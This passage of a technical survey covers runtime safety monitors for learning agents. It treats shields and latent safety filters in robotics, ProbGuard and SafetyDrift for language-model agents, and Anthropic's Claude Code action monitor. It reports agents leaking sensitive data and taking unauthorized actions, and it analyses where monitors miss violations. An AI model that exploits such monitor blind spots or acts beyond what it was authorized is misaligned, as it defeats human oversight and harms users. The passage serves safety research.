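For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. Then m = ln(40) / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 futures are enough.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, because each future contributes only a yes or a no. The same 738 futures would be enough for the driving agent's 10¹⁵ states or for a camera image. But an error of at most 0.01 requires about 18,400 futures. The confidence applies to each verdict separately, so over a 30-step driving episode the formula allows an average of 1.5 verdicts with an error above the chosen limit.

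Goodall and Belardinelli set the risk limit at 10% and subtracted a safety margin of 9 percentage points for estimation error. The shield therefore allows an action only if at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe, which means at most five of the 512 can contain a violation. This is much stricter than the stated limit. If the true risk is 2%, about ten futures will contain a violation on average, and the shield will block the action more than nine times out of ten.

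### The world model's own error

More samples bring the estimate closer to the risk in the world model, which may differ from the real risk. For example, if the world model has never learned that another car can cut in, its simulated futures will not include collisions caused this way, however many are sampled.

Goodall and Belardinelli therefore prove a second result that accounts for the model's error. Let α be the world model's largest error, across all states, in the probability of any event at the next step. They require α to be at most ε/n, where n is the horizon, and allow half of the total error ε for the model and half for sampling.

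However, the proof underestimates how quickly the model's errors add up. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the theorem allows α = 0.003. If the world model predicts no violations but the real risk is 0.3% at each step, the real risk over 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6%. The proof limits the model's part of the error to 4.5%. Requiring α to be at most ε/(2n) solves this. The later version of the theorem in Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, measures the model's error differently, and its condition is strict enough to imply this bound.

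Covering both sources of error also takes four times as many futures. Keeping the total error within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 2,950 futures and a world model whose next-step probabilities are all correct to within 0.083 percentage points. The experiments used 512 futures and a 9-point margin, which gives about 87% confidence that the shield doesn't underestimate the risk by more than the margin, and only if the world model is accurate enough.

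Nobody can check that condition for a camera image, because the true probabilities are unknown. Even in a small grid world, meeting it takes a lot of data. Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how much data is needed by a model that counts how often each action leads to each next state. With four actions, four possible next states and the settings above, the model needs about 46 million trials of each action in each state. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the researchers point out that accuracy may matter only in the states relevant to safety. But the number of states, which had no effect on sampling, still determines how much data the model needs.

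The guarantee also assumes that the latent state retains everything in past images that helps determine the true state. If it does, reducing the error in predicted latent states, as Dreamer's training roughly does, also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted true states.

### Tests on Atari games and a simulated robot

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, with screen images as input. The rules included not crashing in the racing game Enduro and not surfacing without a rescued diver in the submarine game Seaquest. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The table compares an ordinary Dreamer agent, the same agent with the shield, and a version that receives an adjustable penalty for violations.

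| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

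The shield reduced violations in every game, from a 21% reduction in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. The shielded agent still crashed in Enduro about once every 76 steps, and two older learning methods with no shield or world model had fewer violations in that game. The counts cover all of training, including the early stages when the world model and backup policy have learned almost nothing, so a shield with a fully trained model might do better.

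Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the scores especially uncertain. In the first version of the study, the shield lowered the best Seaquest score from 11,400 to 7,040, while in the second it raised the score thirtyfold. The two versions used different generations of Dreamer and different rules for surfacing, but chance may explain much of the reversal. Violations fell more consistently. In the first version, they fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest.

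The 2024 study repeated each experiment with five random seeds, in a simulator where a robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The robot's only input was a 64-by-64-pixel image. In the simplest task, the shielded agent had about 9,400 violations, compared with 25,000 for the agent with an adjustable penalty. The counts were 29,700 and 52,200 in a harder version, and 11,400 and 28,600 with a car-like robot. The shielded agents learned more slowly and collected less reward.

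In these tasks the shortest route often crosses a hazard, so the agent kept steering towards it and the shield kept stopping the agent. With the original shield, rewards varied widely between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore added a penalty for predicted violations to the agent's training, and the figures above are for this version. When they extended training in the simplest task to 10 million frames, performance with this penalty seemed to become unstable again, but it stayed steady with two more elaborate penalties.

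### A value for states that are doomed to fail

Nakamura and colleagues developed the second kind of monitor, the latent safety filter. They start from a function ℓ(z), provided by the classifier trained on labelled images, that is negative when the latent state z represents a failure and positive otherwise.

A failure can become unavoidable long before it is visible. If a robot has just yanked an open bag upwards by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. To find such states, the filter learns a safety value V(z) that satisfies the safety Bellman equation

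V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next latent state after action a, and E is the average over the next states that the world model predicts. In a predictable world, V(z) is the lowest value that ℓ will ever reach if the robot acts as safely as possible. A negative value means that the robot has failed or is doomed to.

For example, suppose a car is two metres from a wall and moving at three metres per step. Each time it brakes, its speed falls by one metre per step. Let ℓ be the distance to the wall, with a negative value meaning a crash. If the car brakes at every step, it moves two metres and then one metre, so ℓ falls from 2 to 0 and then to −1. At the start, ℓ is 2 but V is already −1. If the car had started four metres away, it would have stopped one metre from the wall, and V would have been 1.

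An ordinary Q-value adds up rewards, so later success can make up for an earlier crash. The minimum in the safety equation prevents this, but the average over next states can still hide a risk. If an action leads to a state with value 1 90% of the time and to a state with value −1 10% of the time, the average is 0.8 and the filter treats the action as safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead.

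The equation can't be solved exactly for hundreds of variables, so a network learns to approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This training also produces a backup policy, without dangerous practice on the real robot. While the robot is working, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If that state's value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

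As in a probabilistic shield, the safety value of a proposed action is calculated assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, so the same filter can supervise different agents, including a human operator.

### Tests on a vehicle, a cluttered table and a robot arm

Nakamura and colleagues first used a task simple enough to solve exactly. A simulated vehicle moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. Its true state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so a standard method can calculate the safety value on a fine grid. The filter received only images and the heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. They compared the filter with a network that learned the safety value from the true state.

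| Result | Filter with images | Filter with true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe | about 1% | about 5% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe | about 3% | about 1% |
| F1-score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Safe starting states from which the backup policy avoided the obstacle | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The image-based filter was almost as accurate overall as the one that used the true state, and it missed fewer unsafe states. The F1-score of 0.984 measures how well it recognizes safe states, which make up 78% of the total. The F1-score for unsafe states, calculated from the same figures, would be about 0.95. The test conditions were also favourable, because random steering covered nearly every situation and the simulator labelled each image correctly.

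In the second test, a simulated arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected that they had fallen at step 28.

Without a filter, the arm knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 runs (36%), although its training had penalized this. With the latent safety filter, it did so in 10 of 50 (20%), a difference that could still be partly due to chance. In both cases, the arm completed the task safely in all the other runs. A competing filter used the same world model but estimated the probability of a violation. With a 10% risk threshold, it allowed failures in 28% of runs. With a 5% threshold, it allowed failures in 22%, but the arm left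 the task unfinished in 70%.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator picked up the bag without spilling, and in another 150 the operator spilled some. One researcher labelled the recordings in about two and a half hours by marking when each spill began.

To test the filter, the researchers deliberately trained a poor policy. They sealed the bag for the demonstrations so that nothing could fall out, and the policy learned to lift it by its closed end. With the bag open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise in only about 3% of such experiments. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single sweet, while the unfiltered policy often emptied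 most of the bag.

A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with a competent policy. But the 63.6% fall applies to a policy built to fail, and is weak evidence of how much the filter would help a robot that rarely makes mistakes.

### Simulated futures outside the training data

A world model produces a prediction for every action, including actions unlike any in its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how this can mislead a safety filter. They trained a world model on data from a simulated vehicle that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they simulated a drive into that area, the vehicle jumped to a safe position in the predicted images. A filter that learned its safety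 values from such predictions would treat the drive as harmless.

The false prediction looks familiar, so checking the predicted scene for familiarity doesn't catch it. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the model was trained on enough examples of the proposed action in situations like the current one. They train several networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where the data contains fewer examples.

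The filter measures their disagreement u and treats a prediction as a failure if u exceeds a limit c. The function ℓ(z) in the safety equation then becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(c − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The safety value therefore turns negative in states from which the robot can't avoid either a known failure or a situation that the model can't predict. This lets the robot turn back while its predictions are still reliable.

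The researchers choose the limit c using recorded runs held out of training, so that familiar runs seldom exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar situations. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the resulting filter accepted 93% of safe states and rejected 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states rejected to 43%. A filter that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar rejected 56%.

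Seo and colleagues then tested filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement limit | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
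| With limit on total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The filter with the disagreement limit had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter but replaced actions about five times as often. The variant in the last row also reacts to randomness in the environment, which more data would not remove. It prevented slightly more failures but completed far fewer tasks. Two other methods that only trained the value to be more pessimistic had failure rates of 33% and 41%, so general caution did not produce the same benefit.

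The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm that played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the world model on 720 runs, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

The networks can agree and still be wrong, because they are trained on the same data and can share the same error. They are also separate from the world model whose reliability they are supposed to measure. The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

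### Details that the latent state leaves out

A filter can't react to an obstacle that the encoder has left out of the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures the effect of such omissions. The study divides latent states and actions into groups of similar cases, called cells. Its measure, the overlap, is the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe case.

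Suppose a cell contains nine safe cases and one unsafe case. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the unsafe case only by rejecting all ten. If it has to reject every unsafe case in the data, it must also reject every safe case that shares a cell with one, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe cases it can reject. A classifier can do better by distinguishing cases within a cell, unless their latent states are identical.

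Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a different place in each episode, and only the camera image shows where. The world model learned from 1,600 episodes of random pushes. The researchers compared the latent states of a world model trained without safety labels, a world model trained with them, and a separate encoder trained only to predict safety.

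They used recorded hazards to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazards. In the table, a block hazard is an action that is unsafe only because of the block. The last column covers episodes in which the ball could reach the goal.

| Source of latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
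| World model with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner without any filter also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut these to 6% and 1% without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters stopped the planner so often that it reached only about half as many goals.

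To check whether the latent state represented the block at all, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the proposed action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. With the latent state from the unlabelled world model, the filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. With the separate encoder, it decided correctly in both scenes of 86% of pairs.

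The 2% limit hid this weakness because it applies to all hazards together. The filter could recognize most of them from the ball's position and speed, but it missed 15% of the block hazards. The limit also holds only for hazards like those in the recorded data, where the actions were random, so it may not hold when a planner chooses the actions.

The result may depend on the type of world model. This one was trained to predict its own next latent state and to infer which action led to it, and it could do both without encoding a stationary block. Dreamer also has to reconstruct the whole image, so leaving out a visible block would increase its training error. Mootz and colleagues tested one environment and one world model, and in the planner experiment the separate encoder used a classifier trained together with it. The separate encoder's advantage could therefore be larger or smaller in other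 settings.

### Changes that make the world model wrong

A world model can also fail because the real objects behave differently from those in the recordings. Nakamura and colleagues tested their candy filter with bags that were not in its training data. It prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags. It also prevented spills from the usual red bag on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer and feel like paper. For one bag, the filter began to intervene before the sweets fell out but could not stop them.

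The researchers suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as bags, while the transition model predicted that they would move like the old ones. A limit on disagreement might not catch this error, since all the networks could make the same prediction, that the bag would behave like a Skittles bag. A monitor could instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next image. A large difference would show that the model is wrong, though perhaps too late to prevent the first spill.

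Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (September 2026) proposes adapting the safety analysis when the model's predictions are wrong. Mootz and colleagues cite it when warning that a robot may act unsafely if it relies on predictions outside the training data.

The safety rule may change too. An ordinary latent filter needs a new safety value for every new rule. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the rule by supplying a picture of the situation to avoid. During training, the filter treats random images from the recordings as failures, so it learns to avoid whatever situation the picture shows. For example, a user could make an arm that sweeps clutter off a table avoid one area today and another tomorrow. The researchers report that the filter performs about as well as one trained for a single rule. But the user's picture can't improve the world model's predictions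 of how unfamiliar objects move.

### Cost per decision and training data

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need per decision. Sampled look-ahead with 512 futures of 15 steps runs the transition model 7,680 times and the agent's policy about as often. A graphics card can process the futures in parallel, but the 15 predictions within each future must run in sequence. A latent safety filter does most of its computation during training and makes only one prediction per decision.

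| Method | Work per decision after encoding the image | Training data in one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled look-ahead | 7,680 predictions, plus cost and critic estimates | 10 million steps of an Atari game |
| Latent safety filter | one prediction and one safety value | 1,300 robot runs, 150 with deliberate spills |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | the same, plus predictions from several networks | 720 Jenga runs, 90 of them failures |
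| Separate safety encoder | a second encoding and one classification | 1,600 maze episodes, about 17% of actions hazardous |

Nakamura and colleagues ran their filter on the real arm 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds for each decision. That would be fast enough for the driving agent, which has one second per decision.

The amounts of data are not directly comparable, because the Atari agents were also learning to play, while the robot filters only learned about safety. But all four experiments included examples of violations. The Atari agents broke the rules thousands of times during training, which is harmless in a game but would be dangerous on a road. For the robot arm, the researchers could spill sweets on purpose. Seo and colleagues' test without recorded failures suggests that a filter can sometimes work without such examples, but only if it treats everything unfamiliar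 as dangerous.

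## Experiments with language-model agents and a few safety variables

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads an instruction, such as "summarize the customer feedback and send it to the team", calls a tool that searches a database, reads the result, and keeps calling tools until the task is finished. The agent has no Q-values for a monitor to group. The monitors ProbGuard and SafetyDrift instead describe the agent's situation with a few safety variables and learn from recorded runs how these variables change.

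### A state space of texts and files

*ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state of a tool-using agent into the environment, which consists of databases, files and tools, and the interaction history, which includes the instructions, the tools' outputs and the agent's reasoning.

The history alone has far too many possible values to list. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its context window is the maximum number it can take in at once. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show that a model with T different tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with about Tᴷ states, one for every text that fits in the window. A Markov chain is like an MDP without actions, so each state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state. GPT-3 (2020), with about 50,000 different tokens and a window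 of 2,048, has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. With the same tokens and a window of 128,000, the number of states would have about 600,000 digits.

Most of these texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones at about T · b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. Even if b were only 10, GPT-3 would have about 10²⁰⁵² meaningful states. Every file the agent can edit multiplies this number.

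### Turning a safety rule into yes-or-no questions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) derives the monitor's states from the safety rule. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule contains three yes-or-no questions, called predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each state is a combination of the three answers, so there are at most 2³ = 8 states, however many objects the house contains. A violation occurs when the stove is on and the agent has been away too long.

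This method is called predicate abstraction, and Wang and colleagues credit it to a 1997 paper by Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi. A designer still has to write a program that uses the agent's observations to answer the questions. For the household agent, this program took about 200 lines of code.

ProbGuard then translates each recorded run into a sequence of these states and counts the moves between them. Suppose the recordings contain N moves from a state, n of them to a particular next state, and the designer considers k next states possible. The estimated probability of that move is

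(n + 1) / (N + k)

The formula adds one imaginary observation of every possible move, so moves missing from the recordings still get a nonzero probability. In one of the learned chains, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the state "in the kitchen, stove off". With k = 3, the estimate would be 32/187, or 17.1%, and a possible move that never occurred would get 0.5%. Unlike an interval model, the chain stores a single number for each probability, so the monitor can't distinguish an estimate based on three visits from one based on 3,000.

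A model checker uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach a violation from its current state. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it intervenes when the risk of a violation exceeds 10%. It can halt the agent or add to the agent's instructions a warning that names the rule, the current state and the risky move.

### Violations prevented and tasks lost

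Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o mini. The model's training included reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). The researchers learned a chain for each task from 30 recorded runs. The last two columns of the table compare each result with that of the unmonitored agent.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Violations prevented | Completed tasks lost |
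|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

At the strictest threshold, ProbGuard's halts prevented 94% of violations but lost 82% of completed tasks. This is only slightly better than halting runs at random, which would prevent violations and lose completed tasks in equal proportion. Warnings gave a much better trade-off because the agent could change its plan and carry on. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test an agent that received a general safety reminder at every step, so some of the benefit may come from being reminded about safety rather than from the prediction. The tests also don't show how the monitor would perform on a task for which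 it has no recorded runs.

### Warning times in simulated driving

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They don't say whether its training included reinforcement learning.

Some traffic rules have deadlines. For example, a car has to start moving within ten seconds of the light turning green if the road is clear. For such rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so waiting with nine seconds left is a different state from waiting with one second left.

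The researchers used seven scenarios that ended in a violation, plus a set of safe runs to measure false alarms. The table gives the range of average warning times across the seven scenarios.

| θ | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

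ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in every scenario. But the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe run. At θ = 0.3, which produced no false alarms, the warning came more than six seconds ahead in four scenarios and less than one second ahead in the other three. One warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which would be useless in practice because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to reach a verdict.

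For the household agent, running the model checker at every step took 430 milliseconds on average. Calculating the probabilities in advance reduced this to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and 28 milliseconds for chains with 16 states. Each additional predicate can double the number of states, which Wang and colleagues call a key challenge.

The chains in both experiments also have no statistical guarantee. The researchers calculated that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at least 185 recorded runs, but they used 30. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would hold only if the predicates contained everything that affects what happens next.

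### SafetyDrift's five levels of risk

*SafetyDrift* deals with agents that do office work and programming. Its safety state has three variables:

- The most sensitive data the agent has read: none, public, internal, sensitive, or credentials such as passwords.
- The most powerful tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code, or using the network.
- Whether its actions can be undone: fully, partly, or not at all.

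These variables have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, which twelve rules sort into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. If the current state is (d, t, r) and the next action has the values (d′, t′, r′), the new state is

(max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

The first two variables can therefore never decrease. An agent that has read a password still has that password in its history, even if it reads only public files afterwards. The table gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer feedback.

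| Action | Data | Tool | Can be undone | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the company database | internal | reading | fully | safe |
| Read customers' emails | sensitive | reading | fully | mild |
| Save notes to a file | sensitive | writing files | fully | mild |
| Email the summary | sensitive | network | not at all | violated |

The level jumps from mild to violated in one step, so a monitor that waited for the critical level would miss this violation.

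### A three-state chain by hand

SafetyDrift estimates the probability of each move between levels from recorded runs, then calculates the probability of a violation within a given number of steps. In a made-up chain with three states, the agent has read nothing sensitive in state S, has read sensitive data in D, and has sent that data out in V. From S, the agent stays in S with probability 0.7 and moves to D with probability 0.3. From D, it stays with probability 0.8 and moves to V with probability 0.2. It can never leave V.

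Let f_h be the risk of reaching V within h steps, with f₀ = 0 for both S and D. Then

f_h(D) = 0.2 + 0.8 · f_{h−1}(D)

f_h(S) = 0.7 · f_{h−1}(S) + 0.3 · f_{h−1}(D)

An agent in S can't leak anything in one step. It can leak something within two steps only by moving to D and then to V, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from S | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
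| Risk from D | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

With a horizon of five steps and a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises the alarm as soon as the agent reads sensitive data. It needs to store only two numbers, 0.35 and 0.67, and look up the right one at each step.

With no limit on the number of steps, the risk from both states is 1, because the chain has no state for a finished task. *SafetyDrift* also reports that every agent in its own chains eventually commits a violation if left running. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the risk over a limited number of steps is more informative.

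### Results that task category could explain

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, performed 40 simulated tasks over a total of 357 runs. *SafetyDrift* doesn't specify the version. Anthropic (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the training methods for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so this agent was probably trained with it too.

SafetyDrift uses a separate chain for each of four task categories. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level has an 85% risk of a violation within five steps. In data handling, the risk is between 56% and 67% at every level. In system administration and debugging, it is always below 5%.

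The researchers learned the chains from 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72. They compared it with a keyword filter and with a language model that judged each action, either alone or together with the three most recent actions.

| Monitor | Violations predicted | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
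| Language model, with recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's average lead time was 3.7 steps. The test included only 38 violations and 34 safe runs, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for the share of violations predicted and 5% to 27% for the false-alarm rate.

However, the task category alone could produce almost the same result. Of the 186 violations in all 357 runs, 180 occurred in data-handling and communication tasks, while only 20 of the 171 safe runs came from those categories. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every such task would catch 97% of violations with a false alarm rate of 12%. The published figures therefore don't show that the chains improve detection. The chains may still improve timing, because SafetyDrift waits until the agent reaches the mild level.

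The definition of a violation also affects these results. The rules depend on which tools the agent used but not on what it sent. An email with a properly anonymized summary counts as a leak if the agent read sensitive data beforehand. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, and *SafetyDrift* acknowledges that some of them may have been harmless.

### The cost of classifying an action

*SafetyDrift* states that the complete check takes under 0.001 milliseconds per step, although its results table lists under 0.01. Either figure is plausible for looking up a stored number, but the monitor must first determine which data and tools an action involves. Fixed rules do this for 85% of steps, and a language model classifies the other 15%.

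The study gives no time for this classification. The language model that judged single actions in the comparison took 588 milliseconds per step. If classification takes about as long, it adds an average of 0.15 × 588, or about 88 milliseconds, per step, and over half a second to each step that needs it. SafetyDrift would then be about seven times faster than the language-model judge, not 60,000 times as the study reports. It would still be fast enough for most office tasks, where the agent itself needs time to generate text.

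### Two histories with the same safety state

Both monitors make the Markov assumption that the risk depends only on the current safety state. In the three-state chain, suppose two agents are in state D because they have just read a customer file. One was told to correct a spelling mistake in the file and has a 2% chance per step of sending the data out. The other was told to email a report to a client and has a 38% chance per step. If the recordings contain the same number of steps from each of these situations, the chain learns the average, 20%.

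Over five steps, the true risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, for the first agent and 1 − 0.62⁵, or about 91%, for the second. The monitor calculates 67% for both, so it raises a false alarm for the first and underestimates the risk for the second.

SafetyDrift's data contain a similar case. Starting from the mild level, a single chain for all task categories gives a 46% risk within five steps, but the risk is 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration. Using a separate chain for each category corrects this error but doesn't account for differences between tasks in the same category.

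The researchers also tested whether earlier levels help predict the next one. A chain that used only the current level predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Yet a monitor that also used the previous level predicted the same share of violations, with the same false alarm rate. This only weakly supports the simpler chain, since the task category may account for most of both monitors' success.

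Remembering earlier levels wouldn't help with the two agents in the example either, because both moved from S to D. The monitor would need another variable, such as whether the instructions call for an email. But with every added variable, the designer needs more recorded runs to estimate the probabilities.

### Counts from a deployed coding agent

Neither study tested its monitor on agents in everyday use, and no such results appear to have been published. Anthropic has published counts for a different kind of monitor, which checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this monitor as a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or unauthorized. It evaluates the next action and doesn't calculate the risk of a later violation, so it has no lead time comparable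 to SafetyDrift's. Anthropic doesn't say which models ran the agent in these tests, but it lists reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback among the training methods for its Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models.

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 harmless actions would contain at least one wrong block. The agent can usually find another way to continue, so a wrong block seldom ends the session. The monitor also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

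Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, but it doesn't report how many of these blocks were correct. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with the monitor and in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

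## Why continued learning makes a monitor's predictions uncertain

A warning monitor learns how often one particular version of an agent gets into trouble. Zolfagharian and colleagues list the changing behaviour of learning agents among the difficulties of runtime monitoring, but they stopped training their own agents before they built the monitor. If an agent keeps learning afterwards, the monitor's predictions can become wrong for four separate reasons:

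- The new policy takes the agent into different situations.
- The numbers that the monitor reads change their meaning.
- The environment changes, or a shield's estimates of it are wrong.
- The monitor's own interventions distort what the agent learns.

### How much a small change in policy can change the risk

Suppose in some state the old policy brakes with probability 0.70 and carries on with probability 0.30, while the new policy brakes with probability 0.69 and carries on with probability 0.31. The total variation distance between the two policies in that state is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance in any state.

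An argument known as coupling limits how much this can change the risk. Imagine two copies of the car, one with each policy, that start in the same state and meet the same traffic as long as they act alike. At each step, a single random number between 0 and 1 decides for both. Below 0.69 both brake, above 0.70 both carry on, and only in between do they act differently. Each copy still follows its own policy, but they part with a probability of at most e per step. They therefore stay together for H steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᴴ, and while they are together, either both crash or neither does. The probability of a crash, or of any other event within H steps, can change by at most

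1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

The table gives this limit in percentage points.

| Largest change in any state (e) | Within 30 steps | Within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 87 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the risk rises by the full 26 points only in an extreme case, such as when a safe agent starts to take a fatal action 1% of the time. Learning may also make the agent safer or leave the risk unchanged, as when the new policy differs only in which of two empty lanes it chooses.

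Ten updates that each change the policy by at most 0.001 can together change it by as much as 0.01, which raises the ceiling for 30 steps from 3 percentage points to 26. Engineers should therefore compare the current policy with the version the monitor was built on, rather than with the previous version.

The formula is of little use for the driving agent, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If its old and new policies choose different actions in even one state, e equals 1. The coupling argument also supports a more practical check, in which engineers feed the states from old episodes into the new network and count the episodes where it would have chosen differently at least once. If 40 of 1,000 episodes contain a different choice, the probability of a crash has changed by at most about 4 percentage points, apart from sampling error. This check requires no new driving,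 but it doesn't show what happens after the two policies first choose differently.

A monitor can also become less accurate because the agent spends more time where the monitor was already weak. Suppose the monitor misses 40% of dangerous situations at motorway junctions and 5% of those elsewhere. If junctions account for 10% of dangerous situations, it misses 8.5% overall. If the new policy raises that share to 30%, the monitor misses 15.5% overall, even though its miss rates at junctions and elsewhere have not changed.

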